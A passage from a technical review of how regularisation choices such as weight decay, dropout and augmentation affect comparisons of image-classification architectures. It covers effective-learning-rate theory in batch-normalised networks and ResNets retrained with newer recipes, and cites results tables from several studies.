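| 1%, All-CNN, CIFAR-100 | 9.16 → 9.50 (+0.34) | 9.64 → 9.87 (+0.23) | 9.14 → 11.45 (+2.31) |
| 1%, Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 7.47 → 9.47 (+2.00) | 7.50 → 9.91 (+2.41) | 8.37 → 11.03 (+2.66) |

With augmentation, the regularised and unregularised networks performed about equally when trained on 50% of the data. On 10%, the unregularised networks did better in seven of eight comparisons and averaged 1.8 points higher across all eight. On 1%, they did better in every comparison.

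Without augmentation, the regularised networks did better in all eight comparisons at 50% and 10%, by as much as 10 points. The paper's summary gives a different impression, because it reports each network's accuracy as a share of what the same network achieved on the full dataset. These are the averages without augmentation:

| Share of full-data accuracy kept | Weight decay and dropout | Neither |
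|---|---|---|
| With 50% of the data | 83.20% | 88.11% |
| With 10% of the data | 58.75% | 58.72% |

Hernández-García and König conclude from these ratios that training with regularisers is "even detrimental" to performance. But a ratio only measures how much accuracy a network loses relative to its own starting point, so a network that keeps a smaller share of its accuracy can still be the more accurate one.

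The ratios for the networks in the larger table don't support the conclusion either. For All-CNN and Wide ResNet on CIFAR, the regularised versions kept 91.7% of their accuracy on half the data and 62.6% on a tenth, while the unregularised versions kept 90.3% and 54.8%. The published averages must therefore include other runs in which the unregularised versions kept a larger share, presumably those with DenseNet and ImageNet, for which the paper lists no exact reduced-data accuracies.

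The original All-CNN, which has no batch normalisation, also benefited from its regularisers for longer as the training set shrank. On 80% and 50% of the data, with either kind of augmentation, it did better with them in all eight comparisons, by 0.9 to 6.8 points. On 10% of the data, the results were mixed.

### Why fixed strengths are a poor test on small datasets

In their shorter paper on these experiments, Hernández-García and König suggest that the published regulariser strengths were tuned for the full dataset and did not suit the smaller ones. They accept that retuning might improve the regularised networks, but say it would take considerable time and effort. That is a fair practical argument for augmentation, but it doesn't show which networks would be more accurate after tuning.

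The published weight decay may well have been too weak for the smaller datasets. Wide ResNet's decay time is about 51 passes through all of CIFAR, or 512 passes through a tenth of it, but training lasted only 200 passes. In the language-model experiments described earlier, smaller datasets also needed stronger weight decay.

Dropout could have caused the opposite problem, since it usually requires longer training and these runs were much shorter. With the published batch size and number of passes, Wide ResNet takes about 78,000 steps on the full dataset and about 800 on 1% of it. If dropout did cause this problem, the small-data recipe needed more weight decay and either less dropout or more steps, but switching both regularisers off can't show that.

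### Tuned baselines for small datasets

*Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2021) compared a plain network trained with the usual loss function against eight published methods designed for small datasets, and gave all nine a proper hyperparameter search. Four of the eight methods change the architecture.

The researchers used six datasets: ImageNet, CIFAR-10, and one each of birds, satellite images, skin lesions and medieval handwriting. Most had about 50 training images per class. For CIFAR-10, they tested on ciFAIR-10, which replaces the 3.3% of test images that nearly duplicate training images. The plain network was a 16-layer Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, trained with light augmentation, and a ResNet-50 for the other datasets, most of which used random crops.

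Each method got 100 or 250 search trials, depending on the dataset. The search covered batch size, learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1, weight decays from 0.00001 to 0.1, and any settings specific to the method. Brigato and colleagues chose each method's settings on held-out training images, then used those settings to retrain it ten times on all the training data.

The plain network averaged 67.90% across the six datasets. Only Harmonic Networks, which build their filters from fixed wave patterns, did better, with 68.70%. The third-best method reached 64.92%. The comparison may favour the plain network slightly, because the specialised methods had more settings to search in the same number of trials.

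The original papers had reported gains over much weaker baselines. For three of the architectures, Brigato and colleagues compared their results with the published ones on similar setups. The leads below are derived from their figures, and the published leads are approximate.

| Architecture and dataset | Published lead over plain network | Lead when both are tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Hybrid Networks, CIFAR-10 | about 8 points | −4.0 |
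| Harmonic Networks, CIFAR-10 | about 6 points | −1.7 |
| Full Convolution, ImageNet | about 5 points | −8.4 |

The new architectures did about as well as their inventors had reported, or better, while the plain network gained 6 to 19 points over its published accuracy. This is the clearest case so far of the training recipe producing a gain that had been credited to architecture, although these results come from small amounts of training data and are not records on the full benchmarks.

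Weight decay was an important part of that tuning. On CIFAR-10, a common default (a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001) gave about 46% accuracy, and the best combination gave about 58%. Tuning only the learning rate, with weight decay fixed at a usual value, gave similarly poor results. The best weight decay ranged from 0.00041 to 0.018 across datasets, a factor of 44, so no single published value would have suited them all.

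One of the eight methods comes close to a test of removing weight decay and retuning the other settings. It penalises the network for reacting strongly to small changes in the image. Brigato and colleagues switched weight decay off for this method because its inventors had proposed it as an alternative to weight decay. Even with its own hyperparameter search, it came last, with an average of 55.47%. The extra penalty could have contributed to this result, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of removing weight decay.

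*Image Classification with Small Datasets* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2022) is a larger benchmark that covered ten specialised methods and five datasets, with three different training subsets where possible. Again only one method, from 2019, clearly beat the tuned plain network. The same plain network was about 13 points worse with default settings. Newer methods were not steadily more accurate, and Brigato and colleagues blame poor tuning and a lack of thorough comparisons for "the illusion of frequent progress".

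### Weight decay on 500 images

Brigato and Mougiakakou (2023), in *No Data Augmentation?*, came closer to isolating weight decay. Despite the title, they kept flips and small shifts and left out only more aggressive augmentation. They trained 16-layer Wide ResNets of several widths on 1% of CIFAR-10 (50 images per class), over a grid of ten learning rates and ten weight decays.

The table shows results for the network at ten times the basic width. For each weight decay, it gives the best test accuracy across the learning rates tried, so the learning rate is retuned each time.

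| Weight decay (λ) | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 54.9 |
| 0.00014 | 54.1 |
| 0.00039 | 54.6 |
| 0.00108 | 61.1 |
| 0.003 | 62.4 |
| 0.00834 | 65.2 |
| 0.02321 | 64.1 |
| 0.06458 | 57.4 |

Wide ResNet's published weight decay is 0.0005. The nearest value in this grid, 0.00039, does no better than almost no weight decay, but 0.00834, about 17 times the published strength, adds more than 10 points. An experimenter who compared only the published strength with zero would probably have concluded that weight decay doesn't help on 500 images.

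These are the best scores on the test images, which inflates them somewhat, and the lowest weight decay is small but not zero. Neither problem could plausibly explain a 10-point gap.

The benefit of a wider network also depended on weight decay. With weight decay fixed at λ = 0.00005, widening the network to 22 times its basic width raised the best accuracy from 51.8% to 54.7%. With weight decay tuned as well, the best accuracy rose from 58.4% to 65.5%. The extra width therefore improved accuracy less than half as much when regularisation was poor.

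These results also suggest why the 1% runs in Hernández-García and König's study favoured unregularised networks. The study's best result on 1% of CIFAR-10 was 47.60%, without regularisers and with heavier augmentation. The tuned Wide ResNet in the 2021 benchmark reached 58.22% with weight decay and only light augmentation. The studies used different subsets, networks and training lengths, so weight decay doesn't explain the whole difference. Brigato and Mougiakakou trained for at least 25,000 steps and warn that copying the batch size and number of passes from a larger dataset can leave a network undertrained.

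They also dropped momentum, widened the network and trained for 75,000 steps, and their final network reached 66.5%. Published methods that used much stronger augmentation and a narrower Wide ResNet had reached 65.8 to 67.3%. Hernández-García and König had found that augmentation could replace weight decay and dropout, whereas here well-tuned weight decay, a wider network and longer training made up for the weaker augmentation.

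Tuning is unreliable with so few images, which supports Hernández-García and König's complaint about it. When Brigato and Mougiakakou used a small held-out set to choose settings for the narrowest network, they got 53.3% on the test images, although another combination in the grid reached 59.8%. They got 56.9% when they instead considered only networks that fitted all the training images and chose the one with the smallest weights after the first pass.

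Regulariser strengths may not need retuning after every change of architecture. Brigato and Mougiakakou found that the same combination, a learning rate of 0.18 and a weight decay of 0.00834, worked best at all four network widths, from 0.17 million weights to 83 million. They don't have a full explanation. A tuned weight decay may carry over between widths more easily than a tuned mixture of weight decay and dropout carries over between depths.

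### Sensitivity to weight decay in two architectures

Some architectures also tolerate a badly chosen weight decay better than others. In *On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data*, Frehr, Pontoppidan and colleagues (2026) studied whether blurry images help a network that has few sharp ones. As a check, they trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer with 12 weight decays from 0.001 to 2.5. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. The training data were 10% of the CIFAR-10 images at full resolution, either alone or with the rest shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. They averaged the results over five seeds per setting.

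The vision transformer was considerably more sensitive. Its accuracy rose quickly as weight decay increased from the smallest values, peaked near 0.05 and then gradually declined. Frehr and colleagues conclude that weight decay should ideally be tuned separately for each architecture and experiment. They used AdamW, so these values aren't comparable with the SGD strengths above. They don't mention retuning the learning rate. Their range also excluded zero, so they didn't test training without weight decay.

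The main experiments used a weight decay of 0.05 for both networks, which is about the best value for the vision transformer. With the low-resolution images added, the ResNet-18 reached 77.5% and the vision transformer 73.4%. The ResNet-18's lead would probably have been larger if both had used a weight decay of 0.001.

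## What weight decay and dropout do in a normalised network

Well-chosen weight decay added more than ten points to the accuracy of a Wide ResNet trained on 500 images. When a layer feeds into batch normalisation, the normalised output is the same whether the layer's weights are large or small. The traditional explanation, that weight decay limits overfitting by keeping the weights small and the network simple, therefore fails for such layers.

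In normalised layers, weight decay mainly controls how fast the network learns. Dropout also distorts the statistics that batch normalisation collects during training. Switching either off therefore changes more than the amount of overfitting, and frozen removal measures the combined effect of these changes.

### Why the size of the weights doesn't matter

A unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights w and adds up the results. Batch normalisation then subtracts the mean of these sums over the batch and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling every weight doubles the sums, the mean and the standard deviation, so the final output stays the same. For any positive number α, the training error L therefore satisfies

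L(αw) = L(w)

This property is called scale invariance. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, used it to show that an L2 penalty has no regularising effect on such a layer, because shrinking all the weights can make the penalty arbitrarily small without changing any prediction.

Scale invariance also gives the gradient two properties. Lengthening or shortening w doesn't change L, so the gradient has no component along w and must be perpendicular to it. Differentiating both sides of the equation gives the other property:

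∇L(αw) = ∇L(w) / α

Doubling the weights therefore halves the gradient.

Only the direction of w affects the output, so the useful measure of learning speed is how far each step turns w. If the norm ‖w‖, the length of w, doubles, the gradient halves, and a step of the same length turns w only half as far. The same learning rate η therefore turns w a quarter as much, which is why van Laarhoven defines the effective learning rate as η/‖w‖².

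### The balance between growth and decay

A step perpendicular to w always makes w longer, and weight decay makes it shorter. Let G be the size the gradient would have if the norm were 1, so that its actual size is G/‖w‖. By Pythagoras' theorem, one step of plain gradient descent with weight decay gives

‖w(t+1)‖² = (1 − ηλ)² · ‖w(t)‖² + η²G² / ‖w(t)‖²

The norm stops changing when growth and decay cancel. Leaving out the tiny (ηλ)² term, this happens when 2ηλ‖w‖² = η²G²/‖w‖², or

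‖w‖⁴ = ηG² / (2λ)

Each step turns the weights by about ηG/‖w‖² radians. At the balanced norm, that comes to

√(2ηλ)

G cancels out, so the turning speed depends only on the learning rate η and the weight decay λ. With Wide ResNet's published CIFAR values, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, each step turns the weights by √(2ηλ) = √0.0001 = 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees.

van Laarhoven found the same balance for the norm but gave the resulting effective learning rate as √(η/λ), which looks like a slip. Dividing η by √(η/λ) gives √(ηλ), and this version also fits van Laarhoven's experiments. In a small normalised network on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate was close to inversely proportional to λ, so the best results kept ηλ roughly constant. The same relationship may explain why Loshchilov and Hutter's best results with SGD lay along a diagonal of their grid. When van Laarhoven rescaled the weights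 to norm 1 after every step, λ hardly mattered unless it was very large.

Most recipes for these networks use momentum, usually with a coefficient of 0.9. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, worked out the balance for a momentum coefficient m:

‖w‖⁴ = ηG² / (2λ(1 − m)), with a turn of √(2ηλ / (1 + m)) per step

With momentum m = 0.9, the norm is about 1.8 times as large as without momentum, and each step turns the weights by 0.007 radians instead of 0.01. The smaller turns don't slow learning, because successive steps point in similar directions. One gradient's contributions to all later steps add up to a turn of √(2ηλ/(1 − m)), or about 0.03 radians.

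### Setting weight decay to zero

Without weight decay, only the growth remains. In plain gradient descent, each step adds about 2η²G² to the fourth power of the norm, so after t steps

‖w(t)‖⁴ ≈ ‖w(0)‖⁴ + 2η²G²t

Once the second term dominates, the effective learning rate is

η / ‖w‖² ≈ 1 / (G√(2t))

Without weight decay, the effective learning rate falls as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps, and each step turns the weights by about 1/√(2t) radians. With batches of 128 CIFAR images, the turn per step drops to 0.01 radians after 5,000 steps, or about 13 passes through the data. If the learning rate η stayed constant for Wide ResNet's full 200 passes, the turn would end at about 0.0025 radians, a quarter of its value with weight decay. Removing weight decay while keeping the other settings fixed therefore changes the effective learning-rate schedule, even though the schedule in the code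 is the same.

Retuning η may not fully compensate for this, because η cancels out of the long-run formula. A higher constant learning rate speeds up the first steps but also lengthens the weights faster, so the turn ends up the same. Similarly, the turn predicted in *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules* (2026) depends on the overall level of the learning rate only when weight decay is used.

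Without weight decay, the learning rate η has to grow as fast as ‖w‖² to keep the direction of the weights changing at a constant rate. In the Wide ResNet example, η has to be multiplied by 1.0001 at every step, which doubles it about every 18 passes through the training data. Kosson and colleagues cite an earlier proof that an exponentially rising learning rate can replace weight decay for scale-invariant weights. A thorough test that removes weight decay and retunes the learning rate should therefore search over the shape of the schedule as well as the starting rate.

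A falling effective learning rate isn't always harmful. Van Laarhoven notes that many training recipes lower the learning rate on purpose, but that a decline caused by growing weights is harder to control and can depend heavily on the first steps of training. The harm from removing weight decay should therefore depend on the recipe's existing learning-rate schedule.

Smaller changes in λ have the same kind of effect. If a new recipe halves λ because it adds other regularisers, the balanced turning speed also falls by 29%.

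### How well the balance describes real training

Kosson and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a constant learning rate and measured the angle through which each layer's weights turned. In the normalised layers, the angle settled at the predicted value. The final layer, which has no normalisation after it, turned more slowly. In other runs, on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate that fell during training, the weights went out of balance towards the end because they couldn't shrink fast enough to keep up with the falling learning rate.

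Later theory supports the general picture but adds some limits. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, both the norm and the turning speed of scale-invariant layers converge to constants, and describes weight decay as an indirect control on turning speed. Amin (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, solved a small normalised regression model exactly and found that its balance point is unstable. At a constant learning rate, the model kept moving around that point without settling. The formulas may therefore be more accurate for averages than for single steps.

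*Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) notes that the assumption that each step is perpendicular to the weights also may not hold for optimisers that transform the gradient, such as Adam. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) makes the same assumption, derives a simple formula for the norm over time, and warns that the formula doesn't predict real norms accurately. The square-root decline is therefore a rough guide to what happens without weight decay, and the best evidence comes from experiments that measured or controlled the norm.

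### Reproducing weight decay's benefit without weight decay

In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), Zhang, Wang and colleagues (not the team behind the Inception experiment) tested whether the effective learning rate explains the benefit of weight decay. They trained VGG-16 and a ResNet-32 with four times the usual width on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, the first layer's effective learning rate fell tenfold over the first 50 passes without weight decay, even though the scheduled rate hadn't changed. With weight decay, the effective rate stayed roughly constant between the scheduled cuts.

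They then applied weight decay to only part of the network. Decay on the normalised layers gave most of the benefit. Decay on the final layer made little difference, although that was the only layer where it could limit the network in the traditional way.

In their most direct test, they trained a network without weight decay and, after each pass, rescaled every normalised layer to the norm it had at the same point in a network trained with weight decay. Rescaling doesn't change the predictions, so it affected only the speed of later learning. It closed almost all of the accuracy gap between the two networks, and adding weight decay to the final layer closed the rest.

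The team's other two mechanisms involve K-FAC, an optimiser that adjusts its steps using the estimated curvature of the training error. In networks without batch normalisation, weight decay with K-FAC made the output much less sensitive to small changes in the image. In normalised networks, weight decay kept a constant in K-FAC from outweighing the curvature estimate as the weights grew. Neither explanation applies to the SGD recipes in the removal experiments.

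Kosson and colleagues got a similar result by a different method. They removed weight decay from AdamW and modified it to hold each unit's weights at a fixed norm and rotate them at the speed predicted for the balance between gradient updates and weight decay. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, ordinary AdamW reached 92.2% accuracy, removing weight decay with the other settings frozen lowered this to 91.1%, and the modified optimiser reached 92.4% with the original settings. For a small vision transformer on ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 72.1%, 69.3% and 71.3%, and light tuning raised the last to 72.5%.

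Raising the learning rate η is an imperfect substitute for weight decay because it also increases the step size for biases, the constants that units add to their sums. Biases usually have no weight decay. When Kosson and colleagues varied η in these experiments while keeping ηλ constant, the balanced turning speed stayed the same, but accuracy still changed because the biases moved faster or slower.

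Some optimisers from 2026 are designed to control the turning speed. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* introduces one that fixes both the norm and the relative length of each step. *Muown Implicitly Performs Angular Step-size Decay* (2026) describes another that follows an explicit schedule of angles, which makes weight decay redundant.

### Accuracy lost without weight decay

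The next table shows Zhang, Wang and colleagues' results with SGD. Each cell gives accuracy with weight decay, accuracy without it, and the change in percentage points.

| Dataset and setup | VGG-16 | ResNet-32 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no normalisation or augmentation | 84.87 → 83.20 (−1.67) | 86.63 → 85.47 (−1.16) |
| CIFAR-10, normalisation only | 88.85 → 86.99 (−1.86) | 90.65 → 86.13 (−4.52) |
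| CIFAR-10, normalisation and augmentation | 93.39 → 91.71 (−1.68) | 95.14 → 92.95 (−2.19) |
| CIFAR-100, normalisation and augmentation | 73.31 → 68.42 (−4.89) | 77.73 → 73.61 (−4.12) |

With augmentation, ResNet-32 led VGG-16 both with and without weight decay. With normalisation but no augmentation, removing weight decay turned its 1.80-point lead into a 0.86-point deficit. The team chose learning rates and decay strengths for each optimiser by grid search on held-out images. If the runs without weight decay got their own learning-rate search, these results show the effect of removing weight decay and retuning, though the search wouldn't have covered the shape of the learning-rate schedule.

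With augmentation, ResNet-32 lost 2.19 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.12 on CIFAR-100, much more than the half a point or less that Wide ResNet lost in Hernández-García and König's study. But that study didn't reproduce Wide ResNet's published accuracies. Its unregularised network was 1.40 points below them on CIFAR-10 and 4.07 below on CIFAR-100, which is closer to ResNet-32's losses. The study may therefore have understated how much a well-trained Wide ResNet gains from weight decay, though this is only a hint because the networks and image preparation differed.

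### When weight decay matters during training

If weight decay worked by penalising large weights in the finished network, it would have to stay on until the end of training. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) tested this in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* by switching weight decay on and off at different times. They trained ResNet-18 and a normalised All-CNN without dropout for 200 passes through CIFAR-10.

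Switching weight decay off after about 100 passes did no measurable harm, and switching it off after 75 even helped All-CNN. Starting it late was much worse. ResNet-18 had a test error of about 7% when weight decay started after 50 passes, compared with 5% when it was on throughout. In another experiment, using weight decay for only the first 50 passes added 1.92 points of accuracy, while using it only from pass 50 to pass 100 added 0.24 points.

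Golatkar and colleagues conclude that regularisation has a critical period early in training. The effective learning rate partly fits this conclusion, since its average over the first 100 passes through the training data correlated more strongly with final accuracy (0.96) than its average over the last 100 (0.85).

The learning-rate schedule could also explain part of the result. The rate fell by 3% after every pass, to 22% of its starting value after 50 passes and 5% after 100. Weight decay weakens with the learning rate, so it had much less effect later in training. The team found a similar pattern with a schedule that cut the rate tenfold every 60 passes, but that schedule also weakens weight decay as training goes on. A test with a constant learning rate was inconclusive because the networks trained poorly.

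The effective learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because Golatkar and colleagues saw similar timing effects in networks without batch normalisation. D'Angelo and colleagues propose a mechanism that doesn't require scale invariance. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, it can keep lowering the training loss by making its weights larger and its predictions more confident. As the loss approaches zero, so does the random variation in the gradient between batches. Weight decay limits the growth of the weights and, with a large learning rate, maintains this variation. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that the variation steers training towards networks that do better on new images. Their experiments support this, with the best test error at an intermediate value of ηλ.

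They also tested whether weight decay helps when the network has almost no opportunity to overfit. They trained ResNet-18 on between 10,000 and 5 million images from an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, with the same number of training steps each time. The network saw each image about 500 times with the smallest set and only about once with the largest. Weight decay lowered test error in both cases, though only slightly with the largest set. It can therefore improve accuracy even when the network can't memorise images through repetition.

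If the best strength changes during training, one fixed λ for the whole network is probably not best. *OUIDecay* (Fernández-Hernández, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) adjusted each layer's weight decay every 500 steps, depending on how evenly the layer's units switched on and off across a batch. This gave the lowest average validation loss in seven of eight comparisons with fixed decay and another adaptive method, over four convolutional networks and three seeds. The scheme could multiply a layer's decay by up to five but cut it by only a third, so some of the gain may come from stronger decay overall. The team tested two base strengths, one five times the other, to guard against this.

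### The norms of Wide ResNet and All-CNN

Hernández-García and König's measurements give a rough idea of how frozen removal changed learning speed in their networks. These are the norms of all the weights at the end of training on CIFAR-10 with light augmentation, for the versions with batch normalisation:

| Regularisers | Wide ResNet | All-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay and dropout | 106.1 | 52.7 |
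| Dropout only | 160.6 | 57.0 |
| Neither | 153.6 | 47.0 |

At the end of training, Wide ResNet's weight norm was 1.45 times as large without weight decay and dropout as with them. The effective learning rate is inversely proportional to the squared norm, so at the same nominal rate it was a little under half as large without the regularisers.

All-CNN changed in the opposite direction, since its norm was smaller without the regularisers, which implies an effective learning rate about 26% higher. Dropout seems to be the reason. Dropout alone raised the norm from 47.0 to 57.0, and adding weight decay reversed less than half of that increase. Dropout makes gradients noisier, and larger gradients lengthen normalised weights faster.

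These are totals over whole networks, measured after the learning rate had fallen, so they don't show how fast any one layer learned or what the norms were early in training, when weight decay seems to matter most. But they suggest that the same frozen removal slowed learning in one architecture and sped it up in the other. This difference in learning speed could change the gap between two networks even if both depended equally on regularisation.

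### Dropout before batch normalisation

Software usually applies dropout by keeping each activation a with probability p and dividing the ones it keeps by p. This leaves the average unchanged but raises the variance by

((1 − p) / p) · E[a²]

where E[a²] is the average squared activation. At test time, dropout is off and the extra variance disappears.

Dropout causes a problem if batch normalisation comes later in the network. During training, batch normalisation keeps a running average of the variance, which includes the extra variation from dropout. At test time dropout is off, but the layer still uses this average to rescale its outputs, so it divides by too large a number. If the activations are independent and average zero, 50% dropout makes the test-time variance half the running average, and the layer's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.71 instead of 1. With 30% dropout, as in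 Wide ResNet, the figure is 0.84. The next layers then receive inputs on a different scale from those in training, and the error can build up.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2018) named this problem in *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift*. They recommend placing dropout after the last batch normalisation layer, where it can't distort the stored statistics.

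Contrary to this advice, Wide ResNet has dropout between the two convolutions of each residual block, with more normalisation further on. Its lower dropout rate should limit the damage, and its width may also help. When many inputs to a unit vary together, their shared variation adds up faster than the independent noise from dropout, so the noise makes up a smaller part of the total.

Hernández-García and König's runs without augmentation or weight decay fit this account. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised Wide ResNet's accuracy from 89.56% to 91.47%. It raised All-CNN's accuracy from 71.98% to 87.59% without batch normalisation, but lowered it from 84.53% to 77.99% with batch normalisation. The variance mismatch can't fully explain that loss of accuracy, because the same normalised network reached 90.04% with both dropout and weight decay.

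An experimenter can check for the mismatch by running the training images through the finished network with dropout off and recalculating the stored means and variances. If accuracy rises, the original statistics were reducing it. Without this check, removing dropout may seem to improve a normalised network only because it corrects the statistics.

Dropout can also help a network fit its training data. In *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) used dropout only at the start of training, on networks too small to fit their data well. These networks reached a lower final training error than the same networks without dropout. They found that early dropout made gradients from different batches point in more similar directions, although researchers usually expect dropout to make gradients noisier. Removing early dropout from such a network could lower accuracy by making the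 training images harder to fit.

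## Old ResNets trained with new recipes

Several teams have retrained residual networks to measure the missing f(A₁, T₂), the accuracy of an old architecture with a newer recipe. ResNet-50 gained more than four points without any change to its layers. Successors of similar size lost most of their published lead over it, while larger networks kept more of theirs.

### A forerunner from 2018

*Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) collected about a dozen small refinements that other papers had mentioned in passing or left in their code. They raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from the published 75.3% to 79.29%, above the 78.90% of SE-ResNeXt-50, a newer design. But SE-ResNeXt-50 was trained with the standard recipe, so this comparison favoured the older network, whereas such comparisons usually favour the newer one.

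The main architectural refinement, ResNet-D, stops the layers that shrink the image from discarding three-quarters of their input, and replaces the large first convolution with three small ones. With the recipe held fixed, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.21% to 77.16%. The next table shows the effect of three changes to the recipe on ResNet-50-D and two other networks. A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate smoothly instead of in steps, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels.

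| Changes so far | ResNet-50-D | Inception V3 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.16 | 77.50 | 71.90 |
| Cosine schedule | 77.91 | 78.19 | 72.83 |
| Label smoothing | 78.31 | 78.40 | 72.93 |
| Mixup, and 200 passes instead of 120 | 79.15 | 78.77 | 73.28 |

Inception V3 starts 0.34 points ahead of ResNet-50-D and finishes 0.38 behind. Both networks got the same changes, which added 1.99 points to ResNet-50-D but only 1.27 to Inception V3. If the noise is around 0.1 points per run, this 0.72-point difference is too large for random seeds to explain.

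The final step, distillation, trains a network to imitate the outputs of a larger one, here a ResNet-152-D. It raised ResNet-50-D's accuracy to 79.29% but lowered the accuracy of the other two networks. Tong He and colleagues suggest that the teacher was too different from those two.

### ResNet-200, one change at a time

In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) started from a 200-layer ResNet and added changes one after another. They report each accuracy as an average of two runs on the ImageNet validation set.

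| Change | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-200, original recipe | | 79.0 |
| Cosine schedule | +0.3 | 79.3 |
| 350 passes instead of 90 | −0.5 | 78.8 |
| Averaging the weights over recent steps | +0.3 | 79.1 |
| Label smoothing | +1.3 | 80.4 |
| Stochastic depth | +0.2 | 80.6 |
| RandAugment (random distortions of the images) | +0.4 | 81.0 |
| Dropout before the final layer | −0.3 | 80.7 |
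| Weight decay of 0.00004 instead of 0.0001 | +1.5 | 82.2 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | +0.7 | 82.9 |
| ResNet-D | +0.5 | 83.4 |

Only the last two rows are architectural changes. Squeeze-and-excitation is a small module that rescales a layer's channels based on the content of the whole image. The training changes account for 3.2 of the 4.4 points. In these results, lowering weight decay gave the largest gain, more than both architectural changes combined.

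The team tuned its settings on a held-out 2% of the ImageNet training set, so selection shouldn't have inflated the validation scores much. On ImageNet's hidden test set, two of the finished networks scored within 0.1 points of their validation accuracy.

That separate set also provides a second measurement of the weight-decay change, and it is much less impressive:

| Network and other regularisers | Effect of lowering λ | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.00004 |
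|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | −1.0 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| ResNet-50, RandAugment and label smoothing | −0.1 | 82.4 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-50, the same plus dropout | +0.5 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| ResNet-200, none | −0.8 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| ResNet-200, RandAugment and label smoothing | −0.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| ResNet-200, the same plus dropout and stochastic depth | +0.2 | 85.3 | 85.5 |

The last row has the same network and regularisers as the step that added 1.5 points, but the gain is 0.2 points. The separate set has about 25,000 images. If exactly one of the two networks is right on 8% of them, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about ±0.35 points, so the 0.2-point gain could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the 1.3-point gap between the two gains, though. The two experiments may have differed in some other setting, such as weight averaging.

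If lowering weight decay added only 0.2 points, the training changes would still account for 1.9 of the remaining 3.1 points, or about 60%. The paper's broad conclusion still holds, but the claim that weight decay mattered more than either architectural change has little support.

### The order of the steps

When a table adds changes one at a time, the gain listed for each can depend on the arbitrary order in which they were added. The ResNet-50 rows above include an example. With RandAugment, label smoothing and the higher weight decay, accuracy is 82.4%. Adding dropout lowers it by 0.2 points, and then lowering weight decay raises it by 0.5. In the reverse order, lowering weight decay reduces accuracy by 0.1 points, and then adding dropout raises it by 0.4. Both orders end at 82.7%, but lowering weight decay appears to help in the first and slightly hurt in the second.

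Bello and colleagues also applied most of the changes to a network that classifies videos. There, they added dropout first, which gained 1.0 point, and lowering weight decay afterwards gained 0.2. Because the task is also different, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, but it is another reason not to assume that lowering weight decay generally adds 1.5 points.

The benefit of longer training also depends on the other changes. The extra passes lowered ResNet-200's accuracy by half a point because it had few regularisers at that stage and overfitted. Chou (2026), in *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, found a similar pattern with augmentation in 522 small vision transformers. Reducing the minimum size of random crops from 25% to 2.5% of the image lowered accuracy from 69.67% to 67.08% with 30 passes through ImageNet, but raised it from 78.86% to 79.80% with 300 passes.

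Chou was investigating a discrepancy between TensorFlow and PyTorch. Both offer "Inception crop" as a standard augmentation, but TensorFlow's version picks small crops more often. When crops could be as small as 5% of the image, this made a difference of 1.8 points after 30 passes and almost none after 300. Two teams following the same written recipe can therefore train with different augmentation if they use different libraries.

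### Why weight decay had to fall

With no other regulariser, both ResNets did better with a weight decay of 0.0001. With several others, they did better with 0.00004, though the difference was small for ResNet-200. Between the two settings, the effect of lowering weight decay shifted by 1.5 points for ResNet-50 and 1.0 for ResNet-200, which is much stronger evidence than the gain in any one row.

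Bello and colleagues attribute this to too much regularisation, so adding one regulariser requires weakening another. They also cite evidence that augmentation shrinks the weights by itself, which reduces the need for weight decay.

But in normalised layers, weight decay also sets the learning speed. By the balance formula, cutting λ by 60% slows the turning of the weights by 37%. Slower turning might suit training with dropout and distorted images, which make the gradients vary more. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the simpler one, because nobody held the turning speed fixed.

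The same figures also make a small removal experiment. Take the full recipe with λ = 0.00004, and remove everything but weight decay:

| | ResNet-50 | ResNet-200 | ResNet-200's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All regularisers | 82.7 | 85.5 | 2.8 |
| Weight decay only, still at 0.00004 | 78.7 | 81.7 | 3.0 |
| Weight decay only, raised to 0.0001 | 79.7 | 82.5 | 2.8 |

Removing RandAugment, label smoothing and dropout while keeping the other settings fixed lowers accuracy by about four points, and retuning a single setting recovers a quarter of that drop. ResNet-200's lead over the shallower network hardly changes. This is good evidence that its lead doesn't come from those three regularisers, although ResNet-200 also used larger images and stochastic depth, and neither network was tested at λ = 0.

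### Three recipes for ResNet-50

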